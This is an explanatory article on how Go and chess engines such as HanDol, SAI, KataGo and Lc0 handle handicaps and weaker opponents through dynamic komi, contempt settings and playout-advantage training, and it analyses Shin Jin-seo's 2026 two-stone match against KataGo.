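If 7.5 points of komi is fair compensation for moving first, Black's first stone is worth 7.5 points. The second stone amounts to a pass by White, which is worth about twice as much, 15 points, because the advantage of having the next move goes from White to Black. The two stones together are then worth about 22.5 points. With the usual half point of komi, Black would be about 22 points ahead. HanDol's komi of 7.5 points left Lee about 15 ahead, roughly two-thirds of the usual handicap.

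Yeo (2019) collects accounts of the first game. HanDol's estimate of its chances of winning started at around 10% and rose to nearly 30% as it surrounded a large group of Lee's stones. Lee's 78th move attacked three of the surrounding white stones. HanDol missed that he could capture them by combining a ladder (a chase in which every move threatens capture) and a net (a loose ring that the stones cannot escape), two techniques that beginners learn. Its estimate fell below 4% after move 87, and it resigned after move 92. The head of the development team said HanDol had not predicted move 78 at all, while Lee said any professional would have played it.

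Several commentators linked the mistake to the handicap. Yoo Chang-hyuk, a professional commenting on television, said that HanDol was stable and accurate in even games but looked uncertain in this one. Kim (2019), in *Lee Se-dol beats Korean-made AI in 1st round*, also reports that Lee's unusually defensive strategy worked. Lee had practised with two stones for about ten days and concluded that defence gave him a better chance.

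Accounts of HanDol's preparation differ. Before the game, NHN said that the engine had trained only on even games and had never played a handicap game. According to a television report that Yeo reproduces, it trained for three years on even games and two months with a two-stone handicap. Both could be true if NHN made its statement before the handicap training began. Either way, HanDol had much less experience with handicap games than with even ones. Unfamiliarity is therefore a plausible cause, but it remains a guess because AlphaGo had made a similar error in an even game.

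Nearly equal win probabilities probably didn't cause the decisive mistake. At an estimate of 30%, the curve has 84% of its maximum slope, so losing three important stones should have clearly lowered the estimate. It is also doubtful that too little calculation was the cause. A player writing as Uberdude in *Lee Sedol v HanDol* (2019), a discussion on a Go forum, gives a figure of two million playouts at move 78. But if the network rated Lee's best moves as very unlikely, few of those playouts would have examined them.

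After Lee's win, HanDol won the second game, which was played without a handicap. According to *Go master Lee Se-dol drops to AI player in final career game* (2021), a report in The Korea Times, Lee had two stones again in the third game, and HanDol won in about 180 moves. According to Uberdude, HanDol misjudged the first fight in a corner. It evaluated Lee's stones as dead and the game as won until Lee saved the stones with a clever move. HanDol then recovered gradually, drew level by about move 100 and was far ahead when Lee resigned.

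HanDol could overcome this handicap without a model of its opponent because Lee made enough mistakes of his own. Two games are too few to measure how well it plays when giving two stones. American Go E-Journal's *Lee Sedol drops to AI player in final career match* (2020) quotes Lee's opinion that some younger players would have beaten HanDol. Before the match, he had said that Fine Art, a stronger Chinese engine, rarely lost to people when it gave two stones but lost strangely when it did.

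### Playing for points

Because Go ends with a score, programmers can keep an engine off the flat part of the curve by giving it imaginary extra points, a method known as dynamic komi. With β at 0.3, an engine that is 15 points behind has a 1.1% chance of winning. If the software adds 13 imaginary points, the estimate rises to 35%, and a two-point gain then raises it to 50%. As the opponent makes mistakes, the software reduces the bonus until the engine is playing for a real win.

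However, the engine plays for the wrong result while the bonus lasts. With 13 extra points, it counts a 12-point loss as a win and may play safely to protect it. Smith describes choosing the bonus as a trade-off, to be settled by experiment, between playing for the wrong result and getting almost no information from the search about how to achieve the right one.

Chess has no score to adjust, so Smith proposed instead giving the network a false count of the moves left before a draw under the fifty-move rule, which lets a player claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or pawn move. He reported no test of the idea.

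SAI builds the adjustment into the engine. Its network estimates *d* and β instead of a single win probability, so the engine can calculate its chances at any number of bonus points. To learn both, the network must train on similar positions at different komi. During self-play, each position had a 2% chance of starting a separate game, with komi reset to make that position fair. Boards on which one side was far behind could therefore become the start of close games, which also made such boards more familiar to the network. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* describes the same technique in a version of KataGo trained to find the best possible score in a single Go problem.

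SAI then uses a family of value functions with two settings, λ and μ, both between 0 and 1. Write *P*(*x*) for the win probability with *x* bonus points. The engine finds the bonus *x*_λ at which

*P*(*x*_λ) = 0.5λ + (1 − λ)*P*(0),

finds *x*_μ in the same way, and averages the win probability over all bonuses between the two. If both settings are 0, the bonus is zero and the result is the ordinary win probability. If both are 1, the engine always evaluates the game as if it were level, and so tries to gain every possible point.

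Suppose an engine is 13 points behind, with β at 0.3 and a win probability of 2%. With λ at 0.5, the target is 0.25 + 0.01 = 26%, and reaching it takes a bonus of about 9.5 points. A two-point gain would raise the estimate from 2.0% to 3.6% with no bonus, and from 26% to 39% with the full bonus. If μ is 0, SAI averages over every bonus from zero to 9.5, so its comparison of moves depends mostly on the larger bonuses, where the differences between moves are greater. When the engine is ahead, the bonus *x*_λ is negative and it plays as if it needed more points.

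Morandin and colleagues tested SAI on a 9-by-9 board by having three strong networks play themselves and three weaker ones. In the games below, the strong networks used the ordinary win probability, and komi moved against them by the number of points shown.

| Points against the strong network | Wins against itself | Against the strongest weak network | Against the middle one | Against the weakest |
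|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49% | 72% | 81% | 97% |
| 4 | 15% | 24% | 74% | 84% |
| 6 | 6% | 8% | 51% | 64% |
| 8 | 2% | 2% | 6% | 16% |

In the row for six points, a strong network won 6% of games against itself and 64% against the weakest opponent from the same starting position. A network that learned from self-play has only one estimate for that position. If that estimate is accurate for a game between equals, it will be about a tenth of the actual win rate against the weakest opponent.

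The new value functions helped less consistently than Morandin and colleagues suggest in their abstract, where they write that SAI can "recover from very severe disadvantage against weak opponents". They tested the functions in four situations where the strong networks rarely won. In one, the weakest network had two handicap stones and White received 6.5 points of komi. Two of the three strong networks won less than 5% of these games with λ at 0. Setting λ to 0.5 raised their win rates to 12.0% and 22.5% but made no noticeable difference to the third. Results in the other three situations were inconsistent, and raising λ to 1 never helped further.

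The change could weaken play against an equal opponent. When the strong networks played themselves, Black won 30.0% of games with the ordinary win probability, 11.5% with λ at 1 and μ at 0, and 0.5% with both at 1. An engine that evaluates a losing position as level has no reason to take the risks it needs to win. Applying the adjustment only when the win probability was above 50% brought the result with λ at 1 and μ at 0 back up to 29.3%, but this rule doesn't help an engine that is behind.

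SAI also played a match against Oh Chimin, a Korean amateur with a rating close to that of some professionals. Oh lost the first three games, in which SAI gave him zero, two and then four points. With six points, he won one game and lost one. SAI used the ordinary win probability throughout, so these results support training at many values of komi but do not test the new value functions. Oh thought that two more points would have won him the third game, and in the fourth, with those two points, he repeated his earlier moves. The two games were identical for 15 moves, until SAI chose a different move. It had no record of the earlier game, but the new komi had changed its evaluation.

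Imaginary points can serve as a crude model of the opponent. If a weaker player is likely to lose about ten points through mistakes in the rest of the game, an engine with a ten-point bonus will estimate its chances about correctly. But the bonus is the same after every move, whether it leads to a simple position or a confusing one, so it cannot help the engine find positions where this opponent would make mistakes. Morandin and colleagues suggest choosing the settings from an estimate of the opponent's strength, and returning to the ordinary win probability once a mistake has made the game close again.

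## How did Shin Jin-seo beat KataGo with two handicap stones in 2026?

Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, played three games against KataGo in Seoul in July 2026, taking two handicap stones in each. He lost the first and won the other two. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese report based on the Korean news agency Yonhap, reports that people in the Go world generally thought even one win would be a success for Shin. Engines had usually won with this handicap. Nate Morse, an American Go teacher whom Lantz interviewed about the match, estimates that Fine Art wins about 90% of its casual two-stone games against professionals.

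Shin chose the handicap himself. In an interview with 김 (2026), *신진서 “AI를 이긴 것이 아니라… 격차를 줄였다는 확신*, he said that an even game was still too hard for a human. He did not consider the result a victory over AI, but it gave him confidence that the gap could shrink.

### The conditions

KataGo received the usual half point of komi, while HanDol had received 7.5 points against Lee Sedol, so Shin started seven points better off than Lee. Most reports put his starting lead at about 18.5 points, with other estimates from 17 to 19. All are somewhat below the 22 points calculated from komi.

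The time limits also favoured Shin. According to *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a report in the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报, he had five hours per game and then 30 seconds a move. KataGo had 20 seconds a move and had to stop calculating during Shin's turns. The second game lasted 290 moves and took about 4 hours and 50 minutes. KataGo can have used at most 48 minutes of that, so Shin used about four hours, an average of 100 seconds a move.

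DoNews' *申真谞受让两子击败KataGo，人机大战扳平比分*, a machine-written news brief, reports that KataGo ran on four RTX 3090 graphics cards with 96 gigabytes of memory in total. Some people who followed the match online mention three cards. Either setup would be a powerful desktop computer, but far less powerful than a data centre.

According to Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026), a course on the three games, the handicap and the extra time were meant to give both sides roughly equal chances. 观察者网 reported that KataGo's estimate of Shin's chance of winning was 99% at the start of the third game, but that figure assumes a copy of KataGo is playing Black. Morse estimates that human professionals win only about 10% of their two-stone games against Fine Art.

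| Game | Result for Shin | Moves | Points lost from a lead of 18.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 July | Lost by resignation | 245 | All of them |
| 19 July | Won by 4.5 points | 290 | 14 |
| 21 July | Won by 11.5 points | 221 | 7 |

### The first game

KataGo's first surprise came on move 3, when it approached one of Shin's corners from unusually far away, a move players call a three-space high approach. Morse says the stronger player in a handicap game often tries something odd early to take the opponent out of familiar positions.

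Shin understood the move in the same way. According to Morse, Shin said afterwards that he had decided KataGo would play to exploit him rather than simply choose the best moves, and that he became too defensive. Later he felt he had to make up for this, so he invaded the centre and started a fight, which he lost. *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽* (이, 2026) reports that he resigned after 245 moves. *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (강, 2026) also mentions an unexpected early move in connection with the heavy defeat.

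Shin later gave another reason. Live in the Future's *The World's Most AI-Like Go Player Just Beat AI* quotes him as saying that he had "simply copied AI moves", which led to heavy fighting and easy losses. Both explanations can be true, since he could have played timidly in the opening and then chosen the sharp moves an engine would recommend. Either way, Shin was acting on a theory about his opponent. If KataGo was not set up to exploit a weaker player, the theory was wrong, and he lost part of an 18-point lead by following it.

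### The flying knife

For the second game, Shin used a plan he had worked on for more than a month, according to *알파고 이후 10년, 다시 만나는 인공지능과 인간* (정, 2026). In the lower right corner he played the flying knife, known in Chinese as "Mi's flying knife". It is a joseki, a standard corner sequence that players study in advance and that gives both sides a roughly even result. Most joseki last only a few moves, but some variations of the flying knife last about 50 and settle around a quarter of the board.

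According to 羊城晚报, Shin aimed to shrink the board so that KataGo had less room to catch up. An even result in the corner left his lead almost unchanged, so KataGo still needed to gain about 18 points, but with only three-quarters of the board remaining. Shin also used little energy and took little risk in the corner because he knew the moves. Morse says Shin had memorised KataGo's own answers.

The rest of the game was much harder. KataGo attacked in the middle game, and Shin said afterwards that the pressure grew until he thought he was losing. He told himself to stay calm and found the right move. According to DoNews, his estimated win probability never fell below 89%. That figure is compatible with his feeling that he was losing, because it assumes engine-level play, and Shin was far more likely than a copy of the engine to make a mistake in the fight.

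According to 羊城晚报, when an engine starts a fight or leaves a weak group of stones undefended, a human opponent is almost certain that it has already found a good continuation. This is partly why people find these fights difficult, and why the usual advice is to avoid them. Shin had to fight anyway, and Morse says nobody had survived a fight like his against a modern engine before. *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026) calls the result the first win over KataGo in an official game.

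### Why KataGo did not leave the sequence

KataGo could have tried to leave the flying knife sequence early. If it had played a different move 30 moves before the end of the sequence, losing, say, a hundredth of a point against perfect play, Shin would have had to work out 15 of his moves at the board instead of remembering them.

Whether this is a good trade depends on how accurately he plays with and without his memory. Let *n* be the number of his moves that would no longer come from memory, *u* the average number of points he loses on a move he has to work out, *m* the average he loses on a memorised move, and *c* the cost of leaving the sequence. Leaving pays when

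*n*(*u* − *m*) > *c*.

The second game gives a rough idea of the size of *u*. Shin made about 145 moves and lost about 14 points of his lead. If 25 of those moves came from memory and cost him nothing, the other 120 cost an average of 14 / 120 ≈ 0.117 points each. Leaving 30 moves early would then have been worth

15 × 0.117 ≈ 1.75 points,

which is 175 times the assumed cost. KataGo could have paid a whole point to leave and still come out ahead. The estimate is probably low, since mistakes in the opening tend to cost more than mistakes near the end, when most of the board is settled. On the other hand, Morse says that the flying knife is one of very few joseki in which a player really should answer most moves, so a departure as cheap as a hundredth of a point may not have been available at every stage.

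KataGo's search does not favour this trade. In its ordinary setting, it models the opponent as a copy of itself, which has no memorised sequences and finds every move in the same way, so *u* and *m* are about equal and the left side of the inequality is zero. Any loss of points is then too large. A difference of a hundredth of a point is smaller than the errors in KataGo's estimates, so the engine might leave the sequence by accident, but not to make its opponent think.

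Setting KataGo to play as the stronger player could make this worse. The setting, called playout doubling advantage, makes it play as if its opponent searched less deeply. A player who searches less deeply is especially likely to go wrong in a long, complicated corner fight, so *m* would be larger than *u* and the engine would have a positive reason to stay. Morse explains the second game by saying that KataGo treated the flying knife as very hard for Shin, who knew it as a pattern. That explanation fits an engine with the setting on, but Morse believes it was off, in which case KataGo had no estimate of how hard the sequence would be for a human.

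To solve this problem, KataGo would need a list of sequences its opponent knows, so that it could predict accurate replies inside them and less accurate ones outside. The list could be short, because few joseki are as long and as forcing as the flying knife. A library of joseki for KataGo's own use would not solve the problem. Morse points out that KataGo plays openings so well because it combines known patterns freely and abandons them when the rest of the board makes another move better, and a fixed list of replies would interfere with that.

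It would also have to vary from player to player. According to Morse, even professionals who have studied the flying knife for years make mistakes in it. Staying in the sequence might be a good choice against one of them.

### The third game

KataGo opened the final game differently, playing its first move on a small corner point in the upper left. Shin answered calmly in the lower right, and both sides built territory without a major fight. At move 80 he launched an attack that gave him a large area of influence from the top of the board to the centre. He turned this into points, then counted the score repeatedly during the endgame, 观察者网 reports. He won by 11.5 points after 221 moves.

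Shin told Kim that he became sure of winning before move 100, when he no longer expected the outlines of the territories to change much. He must have meant mainly the third game, since he had feared losing the second well into the middle game.

According to Morse, Shin gave up a little of his lead at several points to simplify the position and leave fewer ways to go wrong. KataGo's developer, lightvector, had described the same approach in 2020. He guessed that KataGo's suggestions for a player with a huge lead and weaker reading would be solid moves that avoid unnecessary fights, possibly including some that give up a small part of the lead when keeping it would require sharper play.

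The flying knife can explain only part of Shin's success. Accounts of the third game mention no such sequence, yet he lost only half as many points in it as in the second. Memorising a corner sequence was one way to reduce the number of difficult decisions, and playing quietly for territory was another.

After the match with KataGo, Shin told The Korea Economic Daily, in remarks quoted by Live in the Future, that AI's weakness is that it is "too perfect". Even when it is losing, he said, it "refuses to take low-probability gambits". A human professional 18 points behind would start complicated fights that should fail, hoping the opponent would make a mistake.

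KataGo's reward for points may have added to this, because it treats a loss by 4.5 points as better than a loss by 14.5. In the second game KataGo won back 14 points, but it needed 19 to win. The match gave no credit for losing narrowly, so a gamble that would usually have lost another ten points but occasionally won the game might have been the better choice.

### Which settings did KataGo use?

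The most important question about the match is whether KataGo was using its playout doubling advantage, a setting that makes the engine assume it is stronger than its opponent. If it was, Shin beat an engine that was at least playing for mistakes by a weaker opponent. Otherwise, the engine treated him as its equal and evaluated its own position as nearly lost.

The best evidence on whether KataGo's handicap mode was on is second-hand. Morse, who talked a lot with Wu during the match, told Lantz that some of KataGo's handicap features "were tuned down a little bit" this time. He also said the sponsors plan to hold a match every year, and that in the next one KataGo might play with its handicap mode on and be allowed to calculate during Shin's turns, still giving two stones. Presenting this as a stronger version would make little sense if the handicap mode had already been on in July.

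The third move of the first game, however, looked so strange that Morse at first took it as a sign that the handicap mode was on, and he still finds it puzzling. KataGo's search is slightly random, so the engine could in theory have played the move in its ordinary setting, but he calls this "astoundingly unlikely".

Some invented numbers show how much a single move could matter. Suppose an observer was 90% sure before the match that the setting was off. Suppose also that KataGo plays this approach once in a thousand games with the setting off and once in ten with it on. After seeing the move, the observer should put the probability that the setting was on at

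(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.001) ≈ 92%.

KataGo is open source, so anyone who knew which network and how many playouts it used could measure the two frequencies. The real answer would depend heavily on those frequencies and on how much weight the observer gave to Morse's conversations with Wu.

People who discussed the match online also disagree about KataGo's settings. Some had heard that the organisers adjusted it to favour complicated positions. Others say that it played with standard settings and would have done better if set to take more risks. One noticed that the opening of the first game looked adjusted and the third game did not, so the settings may have changed during the match. Neither Wu nor the organisers seem to have published the configuration, but Morse's account makes it more likely than not that the handicap mode was off, at least in the two games Shin won.

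His account of the second game supports this a little. He says that during the long fight KataGo chose some moves that made its chances slightly worse, and that the handicap mode would probably have made the fight harder for Shin and could have won the game. Shin's complaint that the engine would not gamble is weaker evidence. The handicap mode assumes an opponent who searches less deeply, but even in that mode KataGo could reject a gamble that might fool a tired human but would not fool the assumed opponent.

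### Thinking time, Shin's strength and a two-stone gap

KataGo may have lost because it had too little time to think, which is a simpler explanation than any failure to represent something. People who ran KataGo at home during the second game, with far more playouts, sometimes got different moves from those it played. Morse believes that Shin was better than KataGo at reading, the Go term for calculating moves ahead, in all three games, and that KataGo was better at judging which of the resulting positions was best. If he is right, a longer search would have helped KataGo where it was weakest.

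It is uncertain how much calculating during Shin's turns would have helped KataGo. One estimate from the online discussion is that KataGo could complete more than 100,000 playouts in 20 seconds on this hardware, and that playouts beyond 10,000 make little difference to its play. In the second game, it would have had up to six times as long for each move, but much of the extra work would have gone into replies Shin did not play. Even with more playouts, KataGo would have had no estimate of which moves Shin had memorised.

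Shin's own thinking time may have mattered more. In the casual games that Fine Art usually wins, the professional has one minute a move. Shin averaged about 100 seconds a move in the second game and could spend many minutes on a critical decision, such as the one that saved him in the middle game.

He is also an exceptional player. By one commenter's count he is about 120 rating points ahead of the second-ranked professional, which corresponds to an expected score of 67% against the next-best player in the world. Live in the Future cites a 2022 Korean study in which he played KataGo's preferred move 37.5% of the time, against an average of 28.5% for professionals. Results from other professionals are therefore a poor guide to his chances. If he had won two-stone games at the 10% rate that Morse gives for professionals against Fine Art, the probability of winning at least two out of three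 would have been

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%.

With a true win rate of 25%, the chance of winning at least two of the three games would have been about 16%, and with a rate of 50% it would have been exactly half. The result favours the higher rates, but three games are too few to estimate the rate precisely, since two wins out of three are compatible with anything from about 9% to 99%.

The result is unsurprising given Wu's own estimate that KataGo is about two stones stronger than the very best professionals, at tournament-like time limits and if the human uses no tricks designed specifically against engines. He could believe three or four stones for weaker professionals or in very fast games. On this estimate, Shin had an even chance in each game, and the most likely score was 2–1 in one direction or the other. Shin also seems to have used no such tricks. Morse says the known attacks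 on KataGo, which lead it to misjudge certain groups of stones, played no part in his wins.

However, a gap measured in handicap stones depends on how well the engine plays when it gives a handicap. If KataGo plays handicap games badly, its two-stone results will understate how much stronger it is in even games. Wu thinks KataGo plays too straightforwardly in handicap games and has too little information about what people find difficult. An equally strong engine with a better model of its human opponents might need to give Shin three stones for a fair match. The two-stone estimate and KataGo's lack of information about its opponent can therefore both help explain Shin's win.

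Live in the Future infers from the changing margins that the gap between human and engine depends on how the human plays. By its count, which assumes a starting lead of 18 points, Shin lost more than 18 points when he fought in the first game, then 13.5 and 7 when he played quietly. The direction of the effect is plausible and agrees with Shin's own account. But the first game ended in resignation, so it has no final margin, and the second included a major fight. Shin also gave up some of the points he lost in the third game on purpose. Morse notes that a loss of only seven points would suggest Shin could have kept an even game without komi close, but he doesn't believe it. Without a lead to give up, Shin could not have simplified the game in the same way.

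A rematch with the handicap mode on and nothing else changed would be the most useful test, because it would show how much difference that setting makes against the same player. The sponsors plan to let KataGo calculate during Shin's turns as well, which would make it harder to tell what caused any improvement. Shin has said he wants to play the next match at a greater disadvantage, according to 이데일리's *AI 흉내보다 내 바둑 뒀다"...카타고 2연승 거둔 '인간 최강' 신진서* (2026), and a smaller handicap would complicate the comparison further.

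## Can an engine be told that it is the stronger player?

Lc0 and KataGo each have a setting for the difference in strength between the engine and its opponent. Lc0's setting, contempt, adjusts the values the network outputs, so it works with networks trained only on games between equal players. KataGo's setting, playout doubling advantage, is an input to the network, so the network must be specially trained to use it.

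### The draw penalty

The older form of contempt changes the value of a draw. If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, a draw normally counts as 0. An engine with a contempt of *c* counts it as −*c* instead, so the value of a position is

*V* = *W* − *L* − *cD*,

where *W*, *D* and *L* are the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss. A participant in the forum discussion *Stockfish has included WDL stats in engine output* explains the purpose: against a weaker engine, counting draws for less means gambling on more uncertain lines in the hope of a win.

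Suppose a quiet move leads to 5% wins, 90% draws and 5% losses, and a sharp move to 30%, 40% and 30%. Without contempt, both moves have a value of 0. With *c* at 0.1, a draw counts as −0.1, so the quiet move is worth −0.09 and the sharp one −0.04. The engine therefore plays the sharp move, even though its estimated chances of winning and losing are still equal. The formula penalizes draws but doesn't account for the opponent's strength, so it would lead to the same choice against a stronger opponent.

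Lc0 gained a draw penalty in March 2020, intended partly for Armageddon games, in which White must win and a draw counts as a win for Black. According to Leela Chess Zero's *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation*, published in July 2023, the penalty had little effect on which openings Lc0 chose. Armageddon also worked poorly, because White wins too few games from the normal starting position when both sides are strong engines.

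### How Lc0 changes the probabilities

Version 0.30 of Lc0 introduced a different kind of contempt, which Leela Chess Zero's *Releases* describe as a transformation of the network's value output based on Elo ratings. The network estimates separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss, and the new setting changes all three.

The method treats the result of a game as an advantage *m* plus a random swing of typical size *s*. If the total ends above +1, the engine wins. If it ends below −1, the engine loses, and anything in between is a draw. When the swing follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve much like the normal one, the probabilities are

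*W* = 1 / (1 + exp((1 − *m*)/*s*))

*L* = 1 / (1 + exp((1 + *m*)/*s*)).

When *m* is 1, the chance of winning is 50%, whatever the value of *s*. This matches the score Lc0 now displays, on which +1.00 means White has a 50% chance of winning.

The network supplies *W* and *L*, so Lc0 has to work backwards to *m* and *s*. Writing *a* for ln(1/*L* − 1) and *b* for ln(1/*W* − 1), the solution is

*s* = 2 / (*a* + *b*) and *m* = (*a* − *b*) / (*a* + *b*).

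The same model is also used for chess ratings. Ajedrecista, in *WDL contempt of Lc0 is inversely proportional to (drawelo)^2*, noticed that *s* is a constant divided by "drawelo", a measure of draw frequency that engine testers already used. In the same discussion, Oliver Roese traced the equations to BayesElo, Rémi Coulom's rating program, in which the difference between the players' ratings corresponds to *m*.

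Take an even position with *W* and *L* both at 0.20. Then *a* and *b* are both ln 4, or 1.386, which makes *m* zero and *s* about 0.72. If contempt raises *m* to 0.3, the new probabilities are

*W* = 1 / (1 + exp(0.7/0.72)) ≈ 0.27

*L* = 1 / (1 + exp(1.3/0.72)) ≈ 0.14.

The engine's expected score rises from 50% to 57%. Unlike the draw penalty, this adjustment does favour one player.

### Why sharp positions gain more

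Raising *m* by the same amount everywhere would do little to change the engine's choice of move, so Lc0 shifts it more in sharp positions, where both sides have good chances to win. ChessEngineLab, in *Evaluating Sharpness using LC0's WDL*, reports that an Lc0 developer supplied *s*², the measure of sharpness behind contempt. The shift in *m* is *ks*², where *k* grows with the rating difference.

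The square makes sense if the random swing is the sum of many small mistakes. The variance of the swing then grows in proportion to the number of chances to make a mistake, and so does the average gain from facing a more error-prone opponent. The gain should therefore be proportional to the variance, and so to *s*².

The invented positions below are all even between equals. With *k* at 0.58, the middle one is the example above.

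| Position | *W* and *L* between equals | *W* with contempt | *L* with contempt | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 5% each | 6% | 4% | 51% |
| Ordinary | 20% each | 27% | 14% | 57% |
| Sharp | 30% each | 46% | 18% | 64% |

A constant shift of 0.3 would have given expected scores of 55%, 57% and 55%, so the engine would not have preferred the sharp position to the quiet one.

The same arithmetic can stop an engine from exchanging pieces when it gives odds. Suppose it is a knight down and can either allow or avoid an exchange. Raising contempt to *k* = 2 changes the estimates as follows.

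| Move | Win, draw, loss between equals | Expected score | Win, draw, loss with contempt | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange | 1%, 19%, 80% | 10.5% | 3.4%, 43.1%, 53.5% | 25% |
| Keep the pieces | 2%, 15%, 83% | 9.5% | 10.4%, 43.3%, 46.3% | 32% |

Without contempt, the engine exchanges pieces, which it rates one percentage point better than keeping them. With contempt, it rates keeping them seven points better. A draw penalty could also make it keep the pieces, but only if a draw were worth less than a quarter of a point. That would be a strange setting for an engine that is a knight down, because a draw would be a good result for it.

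### Setting the ratings

Lc0 needs two numbers from the user. WDLCalibrationElo is a rating for the engine's side and sets how accurate the play should be. Lower ratings mean more mistakes, a larger *s* and fewer draws. Contempt is the rating difference. The same difference has less effect when WDLCalibrationElo is high, because very strong players give each other fewer chances to make mistakes. The ratings are for fast games, and the team suggests adding about 50 points for each doubling of the thinking time.

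In *Using LC0's WDL to Analyze Games*, a blogger applied the settings to one finished game. A calibration rating of 2800 lowered the probability of a draw, and a contempt of 100 for Black raised Black's winning chances and lowered White's. The graph of the game kept roughly the same shape. Lc0's search still finds tactics far beyond the level of the calibration rating, so contempt does not make it play like someone with that rating.

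By default, Lc0 plays as if its opponent were equally strong. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Engine parameters*, some chess programs automatically send Lc0 an estimate of its rating advantage, which it uses as the contempt value. The user can instead store a list of opponents with a contempt value for each, and Lc0 looks up the name it receives through UCI_Opponent. The opponent's identity can therefore affect Lc0's moves, but only by determining which preset value it uses. The Leela Chess Zero project set contempt to zero for the final match of TCEC, a championship for chess engines, where the opponent was likely to be about as strong.

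Version 0.30 of Leela Chess Zero (Lc0) used a rating scale from matches between engines, which often start from openings that nearly win for one side. Leela Chess Zero's *GM Matthew Sadler on WDL contempt* (2024) gives the example of a player rated 2700 facing one rated 2300. The correct entries for that game were 2750 and 2550, a difference of 200 rather than 400, so entering the human ratings gave Lc0 about twice the intended contempt. Version 0.31 converts the ratings and accepts values down to 1500, while values below 2200 were unreasonable in the earlier version.

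The English grandmaster Matthew Sadler used the earlier version to look for openings against an opponent 400 points weaker. In the Semi-Slav, a solid and well-studied defence, Lc0 recommended offering a pawn on the king's side at move 5. Sadler warns that other engines rate such ideas poorly. If Stockfish took over the position, it would try to reach a worse but defensible endgame. The gamble is worthwhile only if the engine continues to assume a weaker opponent for the rest of the game.

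Readers who copied the settings got mixed results. For one reader, Lc0 still preferred the usual moves after 25 minutes, with an expected score of 52% against 44% for the pawn offer. This changed when he switched to the network Sadler had used. Another reader lowered the calibration rating to about 2000, and Lc0 moved its king into the open between moves 5 and 8. Sadler attributed this to the problem with low ratings. The formula would also favor such king moves if *k* were large enough, since an exposed king makes for a sharp game.

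### Contempt at knight odds

The Lc0 team's first public odds engines combined contempt with ordinary networks. In July 2023 the team suggested a calibration rating of 2700 and a contempt of 250 for knight odds. By early 2024, after several changes, its LeelaKnightOdds account was using 3300 and 450, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess*. Taken literally, these later settings imply an opponent rated 2850, higher than nearly every human player, but the team had evidently tuned them by results rather than to match the people who played.

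The account had played more than 1,800 games in almost three months. The team estimated its strength at knight odds from the games against strong players:

| Type of game | Games | Estimated strength |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid (5 minutes plus 5 seconds a move, or slower) | About 200 | 2630 on the international federation's scale |
| Blitz (3 to 5 minutes, plus 2 or 3 seconds a move) | About 140 | 2700 on the same scale |
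| Bullet (1 minute plus 1 second a move) | About 180 | Above 3400 on Lichess's scale |

In bullet, the engine won 178 games, drew two and lost none against opponents with an average rating of 2560. Longer games helped the humans, who could use the extra time to avoid mistakes. The team suggested that any player who can win at long time limits must have some shorter limit at which the match would be fair, probably in the blitz range for strong grandmasters.

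These results show that an engine can give a knight to very good players without training on odds games. The team reported no comparable games with contempt switched off, so we can't tell from the results how much of the strength came from contempt.

### What contempt leaves unchanged

Contempt has no effect on the policy. The network still favors the moves that would be best against an equal opponent, and the first playouts go to them. With contempt, a gamble with a policy probability of 1% may get a good value, but this only matters if the search visits it often enough. The team therefore recommends at least 10,000 nodes. With fewer, Lc0 tends to play the usual main lines whatever the contempt setting.

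Contempt also leaves the opponent's replies in the search unchanged. In the trap from the first section, which only one reply refutes, the search would find the refutation and send most of its playouts there. Contempt would slightly improve the value of the position after the refutation, but it would not represent the 40% chance that the human misses the refutation. A later method, search-contempt, changes the opponent's replies.

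Contempt also doesn't account for which positions are difficult for people. The adjustment depends only on *W* and *L*, which come from games between copies of the engine. If two positions have the same probabilities, they receive the same adjustment, even if a club player would easily defend one and lose the other. Sadler makes a related objection from a player's point of view, that the setting assumes the game should be wilder against a weaker opponent, when this depends on what each player is good at.

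### KataGo's unequal games

KataGo's developer tried to have the network learn how a difference in strength changes the value of a position. In a training run that began around the end of 2019, one side got up to eight times as many playouts as the other in a small share of the self-play games. The side with fewer playouts received handicap stones or extra komi. A new input showed the network which side it was playing.

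Training rewards both sides for winning, and the weaker side is weaker only because it searches less. It therefore learns to make the game as simple as it can, while the stronger side learns to create complications that work even against an opponent trying to avoid them. According to lightvector, the network first learns from the input that the side with more playouts wins more often than the position would suggest, and then that the difference is larger in messy positions than in simple ones. As it learns this, the policy shifts towards messy positions for the stronger side and away from them for the weaker one.

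Suppose White wins 20% of games between equals from each of two positions, one simple and one complicated. When White gets eight times as many playouts as Black, it wins 30% from the simple position and 55% from the complicated one. A network without the new input has to give both positions the same value. With the input, training pushes their values towards 30% and 55%. Lc0's contempt could value them differently only if they also differed in the probability of a draw, and draws are very rare in Go.

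The difference in playouts exists only in training. When KataGo plays a person with the setting on, it searches as usual, but the input marks KataGo as the stronger side on its own turns and the opponent as the weaker side on theirs. This input changes all the network's outputs, including the policy, so the setting affects KataGo's moves even without thousands of playouts.

### Why the network learns few tricks

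A network that trains against a fixed weak opponent may find one mistake the opponent always makes. It will then win nearly every training game and learn little that helps against anyone else. KataGo's method avoids this because the same network plays both sides.

Suppose the stronger side finds a trap in one corner opening and wins 80% of the games in which it appears. The weaker side also trains on those games, so it soon learns the correct reply or stops entering the opening, and the stronger side no longer has a reason to set the trap. Complicated fights keep some of their value because the weaker side, even if it learns that they are dangerous, still has fewer playouts. Wu expects the remaining strategies to be general ways of using an advantage in calculation, and expects them to carry over to opponents the network has never met.

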